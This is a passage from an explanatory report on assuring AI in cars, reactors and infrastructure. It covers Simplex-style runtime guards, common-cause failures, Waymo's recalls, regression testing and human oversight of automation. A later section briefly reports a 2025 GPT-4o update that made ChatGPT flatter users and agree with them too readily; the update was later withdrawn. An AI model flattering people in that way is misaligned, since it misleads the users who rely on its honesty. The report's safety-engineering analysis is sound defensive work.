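The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

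1. The advanced controller runs the system most of the time. It can be a trained model, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. The simple controller can keep the system safe or return it to safety, and engineers have verified that it does so. It need not match the advanced controller's other functions, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A controller that can only stop the car may be enough.
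3. The switch is a runtime monitor that repeatedly measures the state of the system. It gives control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois teaching slides based on Sha's own, illustrates the idea with a student, Joe, who has to write a sorting program. Joe knows a slow method well but has only a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. A correct fast program earns an A, a correct slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe can ensure he gets at least a B by running the fast program, checking whether its output is correctly sorted, and running the slow program if it is not.

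The slides also argue that a simple backup is a better use of a limited budget than several full versions of the same program. They assume that the chance of a program working throughout a period t depends on its complexity C, the effort E spent on it and a constant k:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Suppose a full program built with the whole budget has a 90% chance of working. Three versions, each built with a third of the budget, would have a 73% chance each, and a majority vote among them would work only 82% of the time, even if they failed independently. If engineers instead spent half the budget on one full program and half on a backup a tenth as complex, the program would work 81% of the time, the backup 98%, and at least one of them 99.6%. The formula behind these figures reflects general experience with software projects and is not a measured law. The 99.6% figure also assumes that the program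 and backup fail independently and that the system always switches correctly between them.

### How fast a guarded car can drive

A car travelling at 15 metres a second (34 miles an hour) towards a stationary lorry needs 15²/(2 × 7.5), or 15 metres, to stop if it can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. If 0.2 seconds pass between a measurement and the start of braking, the car covers another 3 metres. The switch must therefore act when the lorry is at least 18 metres away, even if the AI is about to steer round it. If the switch acts at 16 metres, the car will hit the lorry at about 5.5 metres a second.

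For a speed v, a delay L and a braking rate a, the stopping distance D is:

D = vL + v²/(2a)

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, used this relation in reverse to find the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Their guard uses a laser scanner and a conventional program that detects points rising sharply from the ground. The program does not need to distinguish a person from a lorry. Its geometry is simple enough for them to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at each distance. The scanner had a range of 100 metres, but their figures imply that the program is certain to detect the back of a saloon car only within about 21 metres. With a delay of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit is 17.7 metres a second.

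The same formula gives much lower limits for other conditions. Bansal and colleagues use the rule of thumb that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

| Conditions | Certain detection distance | Braking (metres per second squared) | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 21 metres | 7.5 | 17.7 metres a second (40 mph) |
| Clear and wet | 21 metres | 4 | 13.0 metres a second (29 mph) |
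| Haze, dry road | 10 metres | 7.5 | 12.1 metres a second (27 mph) |
| Dense fog, dry road | 1 metre | 7.5 | 3.6 metres a second (8 mph) |

Bansal and colleagues tested the guard in about 2,400 simulated runs, including some in which they made the AI miss a vehicle ahead. Below the speed limit, the guarded car avoided as many collisions as a car that braked from the first moment. They also ran the program on recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses, but after manual inspection, all were attributed to inaccurate labels or to the program splitting one vehicle into two. The result is encouraging, but the same vehicle can appear in many successive frames, so the recordings contain far fewer than 7,565 separate encounters.

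The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the guard can only brake. The guard also protects only against the AI's failure to detect an obstacle. If the AI misses a deer, the guard brakes until the AI detects it. The guard then releases the brakes, even if the car hits the deer, because the guard cannot determine whether avoiding the deer would cause a worse crash.

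### What a second layer is worth

Suppose an AI component and its guard each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands, as two independent valves would. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as spray covering both sensors, the chance that both fail is:

0.1 × 1/1,000 + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

The guard still makes the system ten times safer than the AI alone, but the system is a hundred times less safe than it would be if the guard and the AI failed independently. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the overall failure rate to about one in 90,000.

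Engineers rarely know what share of failures have a common cause. They can reduce that share by using different sensors, programs and power supplies, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that two layers fail independently. Supporting a claim of one joint failure per million demands would take three million demands without one, by the 3/n formula. Different AI systems may also fail together because some situations are hard to interpret.

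Bloomfield and Rushby propose using a second AI system to reduce how often a guard has to intervene, while relying on the guard for safety. They take the idea from nuclear power. A control system runs the reactor, and a limitation system intervenes when needed to keep it within safe bounds without stopping it. If the reactor still exceeds a safety limit, a separate shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a car, a second AI system could serve as the limitation system and a conventional emergency brake as the shutdown system.

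### Guidance for infrastructure, reactors and aircraft

Governments have given the operators of critical infrastructure similar advice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It sets out four principles:

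- Operators should understand the risks of AI, including the risk that staff lose manual skills, and should train staff to check the AI's output with other instruments.
- They should consider whether AI suits the job at all, or whether an established technology would do.
- They should decide who is responsible for the AI and test it away from live equipment first.
- They should build in oversight and failsafes, and plan for how the AI could fail.

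The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible falsehoods. CISA describes small predictive models as typical near the equipment and language models as typical in business systems, where they may work on data copied from the plant.

CISA holds people responsible for physical safety and recommends limiting how far AI can control equipment without a human in the loop. If an AI component acts directly, a problem can grow before any operator notices. This advice relies on operators catching mistakes, which people don't always do well. CISA also wants failsafes that return the plant to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance thresholds for this switch and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

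CISA's guidance also favors arrangements in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way in. A bad forecast could then mislead an operator but could not directly open a valve. CISA gives the fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and lists the risk that staff replace equipment too early, which costs money but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate.

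In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US consider together how serious an AI failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. By these measures, a tool for searching maintenance records would need much less scrutiny than one that decided when to shut down a reactor.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with a person, and Level 3 acts with little or no supervision. The agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only the first two. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. For drones, F3269-17, an industry guideline that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, endorses conventional guards around components that engineers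 cannot assure.

Bloomfield and Rushby attach rough failure rates to levels of assurance: one in 1,000 for weak assurance, one in a million for modest and one in a billion for strong. Operating experience and statistical tests, with some analysis, can support a claim of modest assurance. For stronger claims, engineers have to analyse the design, or rely more on guards if they cannot analyse the AI.

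### When the guard needs the same information

A guard can be simple if the limit it enforces is simple. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a marked block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can locate the drone and turn it back at the boundary, whatever the AI does.

City driving is harder because the guard needs information about what is around the car. Many proposed guards, including Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' rules, check the AI's planned path against the AI's own list of nearby objects. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, such a guard will approve a path through the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, and the table summarises four of them.

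| Arrangement | What happens if the main AI misses a pedestrian | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Nothing intervenes | No |
| AI, with a guard that uses the AI's list of objects | The guard misses the pedestrian too | No |
| AI, with a conventional guard that has its own sensors | The guard brakes if it detects the pedestrian | Yes, but only for hazards the guard can detect |
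| Two different AI perception systems, with a conventional guard behind them | The second system may react early, and the guard brakes if it does not | Yes, with fewer emergency stops |

Even separate sensors do not help if the software that combines their data is poor. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and "other", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on those labels would have had the same problem. Supporters of simple guards can point out that braking for a solid object does not require a label. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can avoid obstacles without classifying them, provided it knows which areas they occupy.

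Critics can reply that a guard this simple will miss many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification that sorts human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, only some of which a forward emergency brake addresses. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes gave some protection against hitting the car in front but none against side-on crashes at junctions. One reply is to narrow the system's task so that it faces fewer hazards. A shuttle on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists, although it is less useful than one that can share the road.

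In software, a guard may need the same judgement as the AI. A company can stop a coding agent from deleting customer records by denying it permission, without evaluating its code. But a guard that checks whether the agent's change to a billing program is correct would need to understand billing about as well as the agent does.

Some engineers would use machine learning in the guard itself. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows this. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) says that safety components that use machine learning will need approval from an independent assessor, but that assessors still lack an accepted, systematic method for such approvals. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow an AI guard as one layer, as long as a conventionally assured guard backed it up.

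### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car could also slow down or stop whenever out-of-distribution detection flags an input unlike those its AI was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish three cases. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which lies outside its operational design domain. It might encounter a European sign so rare that the training images hardly include it. Or it might encounter a sign that the training images include but the model failed to learn.

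Software that compares new images with the training images has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one. It could easily miss the sign that the model failed to learn, because the training data included similar images. For the same reason, it can miss ordinary mistakes, such as the model failing to detect a pedestrian in good light.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the software catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million images, it would catch 95 unfamiliar ones, miss five and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a car that stopped at every alarm would be useless. CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real problems.

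Alarms of this kind can still be useful if the response is mild. A car could slow slightly after one alarm and pull over only if the alarms continued. Engineers can also study the alarms later to find gaps in the training data. But the safety case should not assume that the software will catch every input the AI gets wrong, so the car needs a guard that works when no alarm sounds.

### When stopping is dangerous

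The simplest fallback is to stop, which is often right for a train or a factory robot, but a drone that stops its motors falls. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the operating reactors at Fukushima shut down as designed, but their fuel still produced heat, and the tsunami that followed knocked out most of the power for cooling. Even after the shutdown, the plant's safety depended on equipment that one event could disable.

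Stopping can also harm people outside a car. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. In October 2023 a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her several yards. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, but this car did not detect the pedestrian underneath it and should have stayed where it was.

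Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, a forward radar could trigger the brakes. On a motorway, a guard with a longer range could slow the car gradually. The car would need to detect reliably which conditions it was in, and they think this may be simple enough to do without AI. Using several guards would make the responses less crude, but engineers would have to verify more guards and the switching between them. Engineers would also need to consider whether a fallback could become overloaded if many cars used it at once.

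### The cost of tight limits

A guard has to intervene before danger is certain, so it will sometimes interrupt an AI that was doing well. How often this happens depends on the simple controller, because the switch can leave the AI in charge only in states from which engineers have proved that the simple controller can recover. If they can prove this for only a small set of states, the AI has little freedom and much of its benefit is lost.

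Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this drawback in a driving simulator. They made the AI miss an obstacle and compared three versions of the car, with ten runs of each in two situations. The first guard treated every nearby obstacle as a threat. The second also used the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries, and merely eased off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane.

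| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: journeys completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI with the cautious guard | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| AI with the guard that uses lane boundaries | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The cautious guard prevented every collision but made the car nearly useless beside a parked vehicle. The second guard restored much of the car's usefulness by relying on one of the AI's outputs, a practice that safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if that output does not feed into the obstacle detector or depend on it. A guard would lose the guarantee if it used an earlier processing step that the detector also relied on, because one fault could then disable both.

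The proof assumes that the lane estimate is correct when the obstacle detector fails. In the experiment, both outputs came from a single network using the same camera and laser data, so glare or a faulty sensor could plausibly make both wrong. The guard might then treat an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane. The increase from one completed journey to seven therefore comes with a new possible common-cause failure, and ten runs per situation are too few to show how often it would occur.

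Other researchers try to enlarge the set of recoverable states without trusting the AI. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) adjust the limits to current conditions and switch between several simple controllers, so that the robot is not always held to worst-case limits. Their robot stayed safe when they introduced faults.

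A guard can also alert the AI to a problem before taking over. In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues' guard sent the location of a missed obstacle to the car's planning software, which changed lanes in time to complete 29 of 39 journeys. This works only if the planning software reacts before the guard has to brake.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case where the layers conflict. The main AI recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A second AI system that also treated the box as an obstruction could have changed lanes earlier. To avoid such conflicts, engineers have to design the layers together without building the same mistaken assumption into all of them.

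## Whether evidence holds after the software or the conditions change

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on many successive versions of its software, so anyone who relies on that record is using evidence about old versions to judge the current one. The same problem arises when the cars move to a new city or start using a new kind of road. Each of the four views depends on something staying the same.

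| Basis for trust | Assumption after a software update | Assumption in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Operating record | The new version is at least as safe as the versions that drove the miles | Streets, weather and traffic are similar enough |
| Safety case | Reviewers can tell which claims the update affects, and have new evidence for those | The list of hazards and the test data cover the new place |
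| Mathematical proof | Someone has repeated the proof for the new code | The world model is still accurate |
| Safeguards | The new AI fails only in ways the guard can catch | The guard's sensors and limits still suit the conditions |

Proofs are the most sensitive to software changes, because changing one instruction can invalidate them. But a computer can recheck a proof, and AI agents can now repair one far faster than people can. Guards are the least sensitive to changes in the AI, because their designers never relied on it. Both still depend on the conditions where the system operates, such as how well a car can brake on the local roads.

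A particular change can prompt a new review of a safety case. When Waymo expanded into more of California and added a new vehicle, the Ojai, it asked the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo's published crash comparison covers only ordinary streets. The company began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Its cars had trouble with freeway lanes closed for construction.

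On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo halted freeway rides in the Bay Area, Phoenix, Miami and Los Angeles.

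Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. Recalls of this kind are usually software updates, so the cars do not go back to a garage. Waymo reported two causes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed both behaviours, made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and enabled remote staff to give more help. Every car had the update by 29 June. The filing says freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but the Los Angeles report puts the return in late July.

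By October, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two events that drew the state's attention. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

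On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars had entered these zones after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and its driverless service continues on ordinary streets.

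*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for this by the end of November, so it had stopped its cars from using freeways. The second concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

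The June update clearly did not solve the problem, but how much it helped is hard to tell. Waymo's first filing describes 13 cars entering closures in the 38 days to 18 May, and the later one describes 11 incidents in 40 days. One incident can involve several cars, and the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. Nobody can calculate a rate without the mileage.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the closures and called the recent events "largely isolated incidents". The problem would therefore not have appeared in crash records. A simple emergency brake might not have helped either, because there is no obstacle in the gap between two cones.

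### The school buses

A software update can also break something that worked before, which engineers call a regression. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another Waymo filing, explains how this happened. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and move on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before that release.

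Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district wrote in a letter that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

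At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software fix could work as designed without preventing an incident like this, so the number of violations after November 2025 does not show whether that fix was faulty.

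*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This suggests that its cars have improved, but the evidence is weakened because the eight months include the summer holidays and police do not see every violation.

### Safe on average, unsafe in one kind of scene

These failures are compatible with Waymo's low crash rate. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have 37.7 injury crashes over 10 million miles and a Waymo fleet would have 6.7, or 82% fewer.

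Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed lane, and that the fleet is 100 times as likely as human drivers to injure someone there. If closed lanes are as dangerous for human drivers as other roads, the 1,000 miles in closed lanes add only 0.4 injury crashes on average. The fleet's total rises to 7.1, which is still 81% fewer than human drivers have. People working in the closed lane would care much more about the factor of 100, but it hardly changes the overall average, because the average weights each kind of scene by how common it is.

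Cars in a fleet are also more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but seven cars with the same software may all misread it.

Waymo can keep its cars away from situations they handle badly, as it has now done with freeways. According to NHTSA, after a recall over flooded roads earlier in 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a fix. This approach works if the company can tell in advance where the situation will occur, as it can with freeways, but it cannot map every place where a police officer might start directing traffic.

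### How long one version would need

Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death applies to a system that stays the same. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company update from June 2026 that CleanTechnica quotes in *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*. At 4 million, one version would need:

275 million ÷ 4 million per week ≈ 69 weeks

The two releases in the school-bus filing were 11 weeks apart, and in that time the fleet would drive 44 million miles. Even if nobody died, the 3/n formula would give an upper limit of 6.8 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the national rate for human drivers. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times its present size. At the same mileage per car, the larger fleet would take 14 weeks to drive 275 million miles, which is still longer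 than the gap between the two releases.

Injury crashes are common enough to judge a version much sooner. In one week, Waymo would be expected to have about three, and human drivers about 15 over the same distance. That difference is large enough to show within a week or two that a new version is still much better than human drivers. Detecting that it is worse than the last version takes longer. If Waymo investigated whenever it had six or more injury crashes in a week, it would miss a doubled crash rate in more than half of weeks.

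A company can avoid restarting its safety record with each software version by combining the miles driven by all of them. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes was 82% for the miles to both March and June 2026, but the two totals share about 220 million miles, so the figure could hardly have changed. Separate figures for each release would be much better evidence of whether safety carries over from one version to the next.

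Waymo has better evidence that its safety carries over to new cities. In 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan considers the consistency between cities a reason to trust the overall conclusions. The absence of serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which Waymo also cites, adds little, because average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance and would have a 30% chance of having none. All of these results come from city streets, and driving there did not prepare the cars for closed freeway lanes.

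### Testing a version before release

A regression suite is a set of tests that every new software version must pass. After an incident, engineers can turn a recording of the scene into a test and vary it. If the incident involved a school bus, they might change the number of lanes, the traffic behind the car and how long the bus waits. They then run the whole suite after any change, even one that seems unrelated to buses. This would be a good way to catch an interaction like the one in August 2025, provided the suite already included a test in which the bus waited long enough.

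If a new version passes all 300 tests in a varied, representative set of school-bus scenes, its makers can be 95% confident, by the 3/n formula, that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes. A fleet that met 5,000 stopped buses a week could still pass nearly 50 of them illegally. Engineers may also adjust the software until it passes those particular tests, which makes the result less informative about other buses.

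Most of these tests have to run in simulation, because replaying a recording can mislead when the new software behaves differently from the old. If the car now brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind it will not respond, and the replay may show a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Engineers therefore simulate the other road users too, and the result depends on how realistically they behave. Many simulators also give the planning software a correct list of nearby objects. This reduces computing time, but the test cannot show whether the camera software would have missed the cones.

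Engineers can test a simulator by comparing its predictions with real driving. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian, some of which were repeated on a test track with a real car and a dummy. On the track, 93.3% of the encounters that were safe in simulation were also safe, and 62.5% of the unsafe ones were also unsafe. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases, but about one in 15 of its "safe" results was wrong, which is far too many to support a claim about one death in 100 million miles. The experiment was small and used older software, and today's simulators may do better. A company could check its own simulator by publishing a prediction for each release, such as the number of emergency stops per 1,000 miles, and comparing it with what happens.

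### Releasing in stages

Companies can also install a new version on a few cars first and watch for problems. If the new version has a fault, it affects few cars, and the company can restore the old version. Waymo did this with its school-bus fix, which it rolled out to the fleet over 12 days.

A few cars don't drive far enough to reveal rare violations quickly. NHTSA put the Waymo fleet's mileage in October 2025 at about 2 million miles a week. The 12 school-bus citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had first put the August release on 5% of its cars, they would have driven 100,000 miles a week and received one citation every 12 weeks on average. Monitoring the cars for violations that nobody reports would be faster, and Waymo's monitoring did find the first known event, but only after the company had deployed the release widely.

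The trial cars also have to encounter the relevant situations. Cars in a July trial would encounter few school buses, and cars on ordinary streets would encounter no freeway closures. A company could choose the cars and routes to include such situations, but only the ones it anticipates.

### Arguing that a change is small

Testing would be easier if engineers could show that an update affects only one part of the system. In conventional software, they can do this by tracing the changed lines to requirements, but they cannot do the same for a retrained neural network. Even when components are separate, a small change in one can alter how another behaves, as Waymo's new predictions did.

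Engineers can still argue that the new version is probably no worse and allow for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose the old version causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, and thinks it would otherwise be at most ten times as dangerous. The expected rate is then at most:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95

More than half of this figure comes from the 10% chance that the update made things worse. Evidence about the update itself, such as regression tests or an analysis of which components it affects, would reduce that part, but more miles with the old version would not.

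In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues found that an assessor who carries over beliefs about the old version unchanged as the starting point for testing the new one can be too optimistic, even when certain that the new version is better. This is because a terrible system would fail a test quickly, but a slightly improved version of it might fail just rarely enough to pass.

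### When a supplier replaces the model

Waymo knows when its software changes, but a company that uses a supplier's language model may not, as Lee and colleagues pointed out. Suppliers often offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, but they eventually retire them.

A new version of a model can break a product without being less capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. A person would ignore these marks, but a product that ran the output directly would stop working.

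OpenAI's tests missed a change in behaviour in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The regression suite and staged release did not stop it because neither measured the behaviour that had changed.

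An AI system's performance can also change while its model version stays fixed. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not meant to change the model. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic acknowledged in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that its evaluations had not picked up the decline that users were reporting.

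Customers therefore need their own tests. Suppose a water company uses a language model to sort alarms by urgency. It could keep 200 past alarms with their correct urgency ratings and run them through the model every day. If the model usually gets four wrong and one day gets 12 wrong, the company can switch it off and ask the supplier what has changed. But if only five of the 200 alarms concern contaminated water, a new version could become noticeably worse at those while barely changing the total number of errors. The company would do better to set a separate error limit for each kind of dangerous alarm, and to collect or write more examples of the rare ones.

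The time customers need to replace lost evidence depends on the work. A software company whose coding agent releases thousands of changes a week can build a new record of outages within days of an update. A grid operator that needs 150 years of operation to judge the risk of a blackout will never have a useful record for one version. The operator could run the new model alongside the old one for a few months, without showing staff the new model's advice, and examine every case where the two disagree. It would still need limits on what the model can do to the grid, and those limits should hold for every version the supplier runs.

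## Whether people can catch the system's mistakes

Many of the systems described so far rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. A driver watches a Level 2 car, a programmer reads a coding agent's change before customers get it, and a grid operator decides whether to follow a model's advice. If that person catches nine mistakes in ten, the system does about a tenth of the harm the AI would do alone. With the same design, a person who catches only one in ten hardly reduces the harm.

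### What people add, and what automation takes away

People can handle situations that nobody planned for. In February 2024, a Ford that was steering itself under its driver's supervision hit a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing the person inside. Moments earlier, a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the same car. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat such variability in human behaviour as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. People can also refuse to act on a system's output. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Finally, people can answer for their decisions, which machines cannot.

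In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, which is still the best-known case against relying on a person to monitor an automated system. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they could not automate, including rare emergencies. Operators who only watch a plant for years lose practice, so they may control it like beginners and overshoot the target. Yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

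The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over within seconds has had no such preparation. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good way of judging those decisions.

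Later studies support much of this. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Without the automation, the pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next.

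There is also some evidence that using AI can weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The patients or workload may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those who did not. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs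 most.

### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver has to notice the request, interpret it, look at the road, choose an action, carry it out and steady the car, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026). These steps come down to four, which also apply in a control room or a code review:

- Noticing a mistake takes either sustained attention or an alarm that sounds early enough.
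- Understanding it takes up-to-date knowledge of the situation and information that does not come from the AI. The remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals failed at this step.
- Deciding what to do takes a standard to judge the AI against and permission to overrule it.
- Acting takes time, controls that respond and a practised skill.

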